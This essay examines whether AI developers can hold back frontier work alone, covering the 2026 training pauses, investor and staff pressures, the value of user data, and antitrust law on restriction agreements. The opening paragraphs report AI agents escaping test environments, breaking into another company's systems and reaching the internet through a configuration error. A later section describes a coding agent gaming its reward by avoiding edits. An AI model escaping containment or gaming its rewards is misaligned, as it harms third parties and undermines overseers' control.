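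In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They all asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

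That summer, OpenAI nevertheless paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model improves by earning rewards for its actions. Anthropic also paused some training after two incidents involving its own models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

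In September, OpenAI suspended training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

| What the developer held back | For how long | What rivals brought out meanwhile |
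|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 and an experimental version of DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks over the summer | The same two models, at about that time |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
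| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date when reported | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later |

9to5Mac reported the Grok release, and Bloomberg reported the DeepSeek release. Reuters covered Claude Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google covered Gemini 4 Argon, which Google at first offered only to restricted groups. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when the company's largest run restarted.

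Rivals kept releasing products, but the pauses did not force OpenAI or Anthropic to turn away existing customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to The Tech Portal. That revenue came mostly from models already on sale, so any loss from delayed training would appear later.

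OpenAI still reported that its restraint caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI probably lost more sales from holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than from the training pauses, though it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI's agents found ways out of their restricted environments during tests, and that training resumed after the company fixed the weaknesses. These repairs seem to be why the training pauses ended. OpenAI had also pledged to slow or stop development whenever it could not adequately safeguard a system.

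Outsiders can't easily tell whether competition made the pauses shorter than they should have been. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

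Other delays that year were involuntary. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays provide evidence about government pressure but little about whether a firm will hold back alone.

Amodei argued for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He thought that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and OpenAI followed. But according to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators that full access, partly to hide intellectual property.

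*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied by then. No particular incident prompted the decision.

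Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable, especially as METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period he had hoped for in September. Only Anthropic knows how firm its original November date was, and it is too early to tell whether a rival will benefit.

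Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who thought that Anthropic's lobbying contradicted the essay and that people should judge the company by its actions. The delay was at least an action, as was OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers can evidently slow down alone for weeks. But the 2026 cases don't show that they could do so for years, as leaving the assistant market would require.

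### What investors can do about it

Investors pay for training long before a model earns the money back. If a developer gives up the expected revenue, investors can try to replace its managers or refuse to provide more capital.

Anthropic's public shareholders can't easily replace its managers. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal noted that public shareholders can't outvote either the co-founders or the trust.

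A more serious threat is that investors could refuse to provide capital. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and it will need growing sales or more outside money to meet its computing commitments. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips or other computing equipment, were among the investors in its recent $26 billion private placement. For them, a developer that trained fewer models would be both a worse investment and a worse customer.

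When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it became subject to the rules for listed US companies, which must publish results every quarter, report certain major events promptly and avoid misleading investors. The company can still pause under these rules, but shareholders can see the cost each quarter and compare the company with its rivals. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) quoted an analyst who said investors were already asking harder questions about AI companies' losses and returns.

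The rule against misleading investors could also make a safety promise riskier to break. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure. Shareholders might sue if they could show that such a statement was false when he made it. But courts often treat general assurances as too vague to support a claim, so a specific promise with dates would bind the company more tightly.

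Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary company can already defend a pause as good for its long-term value, so public-benefit status matters most when restraint would permanently cost shareholders money, as a restriction agreement might.

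Public benefit corporation status lets a developer hold back but doesn't require it to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and $2 million worth of shares is enough in a listed company. If Anthropic joined a restriction agreement and then left it, members of the public put at risk could not sue under this law to make it rejoin.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that formal control can matter less than money and staff. The non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's investors had no vote on the decision, but Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. The directors had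 accused him of a lack of candour and were not trying to slow AI, but a board that tried to impose a costly restriction could face the same revolt.

Investors can tolerate a short delay. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week because staff feared it could help people make biological weapons. The company was then closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). He released the model because tests showed it was less capable than feared, and the investors did not withdraw.

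The stock market's response to the delay of November 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to about $92, then rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay. Common Dreams reported that he published it on Monday night, which would mean the shares rose before the news. Even a rise afterwards would not prove that investors liked the delay, since AI shares had been swinging sharply for weeks.

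Safe Superintelligence is a better example of investors' willingness to wait for returns. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first, so that commercial pressure would not distort its work. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product. Investors will therefore fund a developer that stays out of the market for assistants.

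Safe Superintelligence's investors were presumably betting on a much larger reward later, since a company that owned the first superintelligence could sell almost anything. A developer of human-blind AI would have to ask investors to give up much of that reward permanently. The amount raised also matters. Anthropic, which had revenue from assistants to show investors, raised about 27 times as much in its public offering as Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

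### Whether restraint attracts staff

Researchers can leave a developer that holds back, even when its investors stay patient. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who worked on Google's early chatbots, left in 2021 because the company would not release their work, and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought both men back.

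Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, when Meta was offering some AI researchers packages reportedly worth over $100 million. He may have moved for reasons other than pay, since Meta also offered a great deal of computing power and products with billions of users. A small company that sells nothing has trouble matching all of this.

Computing power attracts safety researchers too. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. His move suggests that a more careful developer can win staff from a less careful one, but only if it can pay for their experiments.

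Amodei makes a stronger claim for restraint, that rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and sometimes for customers. He calls this a Race to the Top. In his second essay he wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few recruits do so.

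The mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. But thezvi pointed out a weakness in the recruiting evidence. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a practice they care little about, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much candidates value it.

Figures on job moves are somewhat more reliable than stated reasons. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. That fits Amodei's claim, although Anthropic was also growing quickly and offering shares that later became extremely valuable. These figures can't show how many engineers would have joined Anthropic if it had sold no assistants.

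A public listing may weaken the incentive those shares give employees to stay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and most existing shareholders can sell freely after at most 180 days, according to The Tech Portal. Staff who have become rich can afford to choose an employer for its principles, or to leave if a restriction makes the work less interesting.

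Some researchers would probably find technical work more interesting. Periodic Labs, founded by former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, came out of secrecy in 2025 with $300 million to discover new materials using AI and automated laboratories. It recruited from several large AI companies. This shows that a developer can attract good researchers without making a mass-market assistant, although Periodic's models are not human-blind, because it builds on language models. The $300 million would cover only a small part of one year's computing costs at Anthropic.

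## Whether serving people makes a developer's models better

Defection could permanently benefit a developer if its head start let it keep enough of the market after its rivals returned. The head start might do this if serving users while its rivals did not made the developer's models better than theirs.

Users can help a developer improve its models in four ways. The developer can train on their conversations. It can ask them to rate answers or choose between two answers, and train on the results. It can turn the tasks they bring into exercises for later models, and it can spend their payments on computing power. The first three are part of the data flywheel, the loop in which users generate data that improves the product, which then attracts more users. Revenue is not part of the flywheel, because a developer can spend it on any kind of model and can also raise money from investors or a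 government.

A restricted developer falls behind in the technical work it kept if user data makes models better at mathematics and engineering. If the data only makes assistants better at dealing with people, the developer falls behind only in the assistant market, which it has already left.

### When a head start in data lasts

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete on price and improve their products by learning from customers. Some products use what they learn from one customer to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic from drivers' journeys. Others use it to improve the product for that customer alone, as a smart thermostat does when it adjusts to a household. An AI assistant can learn in both ways. With the second kind of learning, a customer loses more by switching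 the longer they have stayed.

In their basic model, a product's value is what it would be worth without any data, plus a gain from learning that eventually stops growing. All customers want the same thing, so one firm serves everyone in each round. When data from some users improves the product for others, the firm that wins once gathers more data and wins every later round.

A latecomer can still win the market if it will eventually make better use of data. Suppose a defector's assistant is worth 14 a year to its users and can't improve further from their data. A returning rival's assistant is worth 10 in its first year, and its value rises by 2 a year until it reaches 16. At a discount factor of 0.9, the defector's product is worth 140 over all future years and the rival's about 149. In the model, the developer with the higher total wins, so the rival takes the market by selling below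 cost at first. At a discount factor of 0.8, the totals are 70 and 69.5, and the defector keeps the market. The defector also keeps it if the two products are identical apart from its head start, because the rival could never earn back the cost of catching up.

Real customers differ more than this, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic can both sell assistants. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, the economists Hagiu and Wright also judged that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, where a product becomes more useful simply because other people use it. A head start would therefore probably give a defector a larger share of the market, but not all of it.

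### Diminishing returns in search and retail

Search engines learn from what people click on, so researchers can measure how much additional data improves their results. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with different amounts of its data on past searches, from 0.1% to 100%. Assessors then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

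For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of searches, its results were still improving when it used all its data, and they were much worse than Google's.

The gains look smaller for Bing, which already has far more data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on the top result. Each doubling of past searches raised that rate by roughly the same small amount. They estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's average rate from 23.5% to 24.8% and would leave Google's share of the US desktop market at 88.9%. They called this part more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions.

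Judging by both studies, a developer returning to the assistant market would soon handle common requests well but could struggle with unusual ones for longer.

Habit might protect a defector more than data does. Allcott and colleagues offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. When they had to choose a search engine afterward, 33% of them stayed with Bing. Most who stayed said it was better than they had expected. A defector could likewise keep customers who never try its rivals' products, even if those products are just as good.

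Retail forecasts also show diminishing returns from more data. Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) tested how the amount of data affected forecasts of weekly sales at Amazon. A longer sales history improved a product's forecast, but the gains shrank as the history grew. Data on more products made almost no difference, which is a reason to doubt that data from one activity will automatically help with another.

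Diminishing returns to user data would limit a defector's lead. Suppose a model's error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of user data and the exponent is invented for illustration. Ten times the data would then cut the error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794. Twice the data would cut it by only 7%, and halving it would take 1,024 times the data.

Suppose a defector has two years of data when a rival returns with none, and both then gather data at the same rate. After one year the defector has three times as much data and about 10% less error. The gap in error shrinks to 7% after two years and to under 2% after ten. But if the defector keeps five times as many users as the rival, the gap settles at about 15%. The lead therefore lasts only if something else, such as habit, keeps users from leaving.

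Small differences in error rate can still matter for long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. Cutting its mistakes by 21% raises that to 45%.

### What developers have gained from their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The company trains Tab on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

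In a simplified version of the method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

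The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used the editor as much as before, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the measured gain therefore came from interrupting people less often with unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test comparing versions on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they could accumulate if a company repeats the process many times.

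Jackson and colleagues wrote that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor could already train Composer in simulated coding environments, so real users mainly added information about how people react. Training on those reactions also went wrong in a new way when Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward.

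Both methods work best with reactions to the current version of the model, so old data loses much of its value. A defector could not rely for long on reactions it had collected while its rivals stayed out of the market, and a rival that won back users could start the same kind of training immediately.

Other developers publish less about what they gain from user data. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, had a 12% higher acceptance rate, but does not report how much of the improvement came from user data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic expected the data to improve coding, analysis and reasoning, but published no measured gain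 with the announcement. The change did not cover commercial customers, who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so a developer's best-paying customers are not necessarily its main source of training data.

Ratings can produce larger gains, at least on tests that resemble them. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. But ArenaHard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena, so the model may have improved only at what Arena users ask for.

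### Progress without many users

If user data were essential, developers with few users would fall far behind. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that technology giants with plenty of user data face stiff competition from start-ups. The Mercatus Center generally opposes heavy regulation, but examples from the industry support its claim. Anthropic has competed with OpenAI despite having far fewer consumers. Cursor receives hundreds of millions of requests a day, yet it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot lets anyone download. The result rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

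A program can replace users as a source of feedback on tasks where it can check the answers. In January 2025, before its chatbot became popular, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training. DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly from other companies' users, since OpenAI accused it of training on ChatGPT's output, but the gain during reinforcement learning came from checked answers.

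Developers can also create training tasks themselves. Cursor deletes a feature from a working program, has the model rebuild it, and checks the result with the program's own tests. It used about 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. GitHub built an automatic grader for suggested edits, which let it train on unlabelled code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) comes closest to what a developer of human-blind AI would want. DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on about 100 million synthetic examples, without human demonstrations, and the system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But few fields have answers as easy to check as geometry's. A chemist has to make a new catalyst to test it, so progress in chemistry depends more on laboratories than on chatbot users or synthetic exercises.

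Most of the other systems started from models trained on human text, which an agreement might also forbid. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) suggests that this training helps even with arithmetic. In its experiments, small language models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves and switch perspectives as if in a conversation. Models first fine-tuned on conversational reasoning improved faster, especially early in training. Giving up human text could therefore set a restricted developer back more than giving up users.

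### Better at mathematics, or better with people

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that training on conversations improves a model's technical skill. After training on conversations about mathematics, a model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The tests covered advanced science as well as mathematics, so some of what the model learned carried over beyond mathematics. But a restricted developer could get much the same information from a program that checks answers as from users who point out wrong ones.

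User conversations were harder to replace when the goal was to suit a particular person. Training on them raised the model's personalization score by 24.3 points. A version trained with rewards that ignored who the user was also got much better at following instructions, but scored far lower on personalization.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training models on ordinary conversations, without any ratings, made them better at following instructions and giving people what they wanted. For mathematics and coding, the paper claims only that the models didn't get worse.

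User data therefore probably helps most in the market that a restricted developer has left. Coding is a partial exception, because much of a coding agent's value comes from working out what a person meant. A developer whose customers wrote formal specifications would lose little by comparison, and its own technical customers could report which proofs, designs or materials worked.

A defector's revenue is a bigger threat to a restricted developer's technical work. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists computing power, data and talent among the key inputs for large AI models. A defector can use the computing power it buys with assistant revenue to train models on mathematics or chemistry. In the five-firm example, a lone defector earns 105 a year while each restricted firm earns 5 from technical work, so the defector could buy 21 times as much computing power. If error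 fell with computing power at the same rate as in the data example, the defector's technical models would make about 26% fewer errors. To close that gap without serving users, a restricted developer would need someone else to pay for the computing power.

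## Antitrust law and agreements between rival developers

A contract, the obvious way to hold developers to a restriction agreement, would probably be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and an agreement between competitors not to sell a popular product restrains trade very directly.

### How US courts would judge the agreement

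Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, harm competition so reliably that courts treat them as per se illegal. A plaintiff then has to prove that the firms made the agreement, and the court will not consider why they made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

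Courts normally treat output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce or sell, as per se illegal. The members of a restriction agreement would cut their output of assistants to zero. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that courts treat agreements to divide a market by product category the same way. That would include a deal in which some developers worked only on science on condition that others worked only on assistants.

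Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. Developers would struggle to use this exception, since they have sold both assistants and technical AI for years without any agreement. They might do better to argue that courts have little experience with agreements of this kind, which Felstead notes is another reason judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule.

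Winning that argument might not help the developers much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so even under the rule of reason a judge may consider only how an agreement affects competition. A developer that defended a restriction agreement on the grounds that competition in assistants endangers the public would be making the same argument as the engineers.

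The developers could try to present safety as a benefit to competition. Buyers can't see whether a model has learned to manipulate them, so they might buy technical AI more readily if a common standard kept human models out of it. The Supreme Court took a similar argument seriously in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), when it refused to condemn a dental association's advertising rules without a fuller inquiry, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims. But this reasoning supports labeling human-blind systems much more than banning everything else. A label would inform buyers and leave assistants on sale, so a plaintiff could point to it as a less restrictive alternative.

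Felstead sees some merit in the view that advanced AI is different, because a catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might then be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by safety tests. He doubts the possibility of leniency would reassure a company's lawyers, since the company would be risking years of litigation and treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' losses). State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials chose not to.

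### Why a stronger agreement is easier to attack

In the five-firm example, an agreement lasts longer if its members make definite commitments, discover violations quickly and punish them. Felstead points out that the same features establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is harder to prove in court but easier for a firm to leave.

He compares the antitrust risk of four versions of a pause proposed by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer that stops work without any understanding with its rivals raises little concern. If the developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, a court could treat it as a per se illegal output restriction. If each instead signs separately with the same outside auditor, they have a somewhat better case for being judged under the rule of reason, though one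 firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The auditor version might suit a restriction agreement slightly better than a pause. An auditor could certify each developer's models as human-blind, and one developer's failure would not have to affect the others. But a developer would gain little protection from defection unless its promise depended on its rivals making the same one. Courts can infer an agreement among competitors from separate contracts with a middleman if each competitor signed on the understanding that the others would too.

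Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so the remaining developers could not expect to collect a contractual fine from a defector. The fifth premise is that no available contract, law or payment would keep firms in the agreement. Antitrust law therefore supports the part of that premise about private contracts.

### Carmakers that agreed to hold back technology

The US government has previously sued companies for restraining innovation. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest US carmakers and their trade association of agreeing since 1953 not to compete in developing and fitting pollution controls. It alleged that the carmakers had told California in 1964 that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

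The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain competition in pollution controls. Because the case never went to trial, developers can learn from it what officials will challenge, but not how a court would have ruled. The 1966 models also suggest that outside suppliers can defeat an agreement to hold back, even when its members control nearly the whole market.

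A similar case in Europe ended in a ruling in July 2021, when the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car could drive between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. This was its first cartel decision based only on collusion over technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

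Both groups of carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas a restriction agreement would hold back one its members considered dangerous. This difference would matter a great deal to public opinion and perhaps to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue, but less to a US court, given the engineers' case.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The US Justice Department offers the first member to report a cartel similar protection from criminal prosecution. Such rewards give members of a secret agreement another reason to defect. They matter less if the developers announce their agreement openly, since there would be little left to report.

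EU law leaves slightly more room for a safety agreement than US law does. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that limit production or technical development, but it exempts those that improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions, and leave real competition in the market. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by the makers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. Buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution.

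This is the closest precedent for an agreement to drop a whole class of product, but people could still buy a machine that washed their clothes, whereas a person who wanted a tutor could not use a theorem prover instead. If all the leading developers agreed to forgo assistants, they would also remove most competition in that market, so the agreement would probably fail the fourth condition.

### Paying a rival to stay out

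A developer with a large share of the assistant market might join only if the others paid it to, and the payment would make the agreement even harder to defend. The maker of AndroGel, a testosterone gel, settled patent lawsuits by paying other drug companies, which agreed to delay their cheaper versions until 2015. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such settlements can break antitrust law even when the delay ends before the patent expires. A large payment that the companies can't otherwise explain suggests that they are sharing monopoly profits.

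The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in *Actavis*, but the drug maker had a patent that might have let it exclude its rivals anyway. Developers have no patent on assistants as a whole. Their agreement would be closer to the one in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), in which one of two firms offering bar review courses stopped offering its course in Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there. The price of the remaining course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

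In both cases, a firm that kept selling paid a competitor not to sell. If every member of a restriction agreement left the assistant market, none would earn a monopoly profit there. But developers that mainly did technical work would still be paying an assistant company to close its business, and a court could condemn that as an output restriction even without a monopoly profit.

### The lawsuit against the 2026 slowdown

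On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California, asking the court to apply Section 1 to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want treble damages and an order stopping the alleged conduct. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their argument is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case.

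In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents, and they treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer that the other companies' leaders accepted. Amodei wrote in the essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

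If the court accepts the plaintiffs' argument that a public exchange of promises to hold back is a conspiracy, developers will find it harder to settle on mutual restraint, even in an assurance game.

The plaintiffs accept the need to slow AI for safety but object to a plan that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

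The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and a court may decide that the leaders' endorsement of a general idea falls short of one. They also have to show how much better Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged slowdown, which nobody can observe. But even a small loss per subscriber could lead to large damages. If slower progress cost each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers $1 a month, they would lose $1.2 billion in a year, and trebling would bring the damages to $3.6 billion. Under US law, one defendant can be liable for the whole amount, including its rivals' share.

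The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the alleged agreement was illegal. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate.

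*Buist* concerns the pace of development, not the kinds of product that developers may sell. The defendants kept selling assistants and could argue that a careful release schedule is part of making a good product. Members of a restriction agreement could not make that argument about a product they had withdrawn, so their defence would probably be weaker.

In November, non-profit groups sued in California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the groups won, the companies would stop under a court order, which carries much less antitrust risk than stopping under an agreement with each other.

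### What officials and critics think of an exemption

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, have shown little interest in supporting one. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collected responses from four current and former officials.

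Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September 2026 that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use safety to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered to meet any lab that had a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance.

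Their predecessors from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. Because officials from both administrations oppose an exemption, a change of government may not help the developers much.

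Kanter's view applies better to shared testing than to a restriction agreement. Two labs can still compete after exchanging information about a security flaw, but not in a market they have both left. A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do needs either coordination or a law that binds them all.

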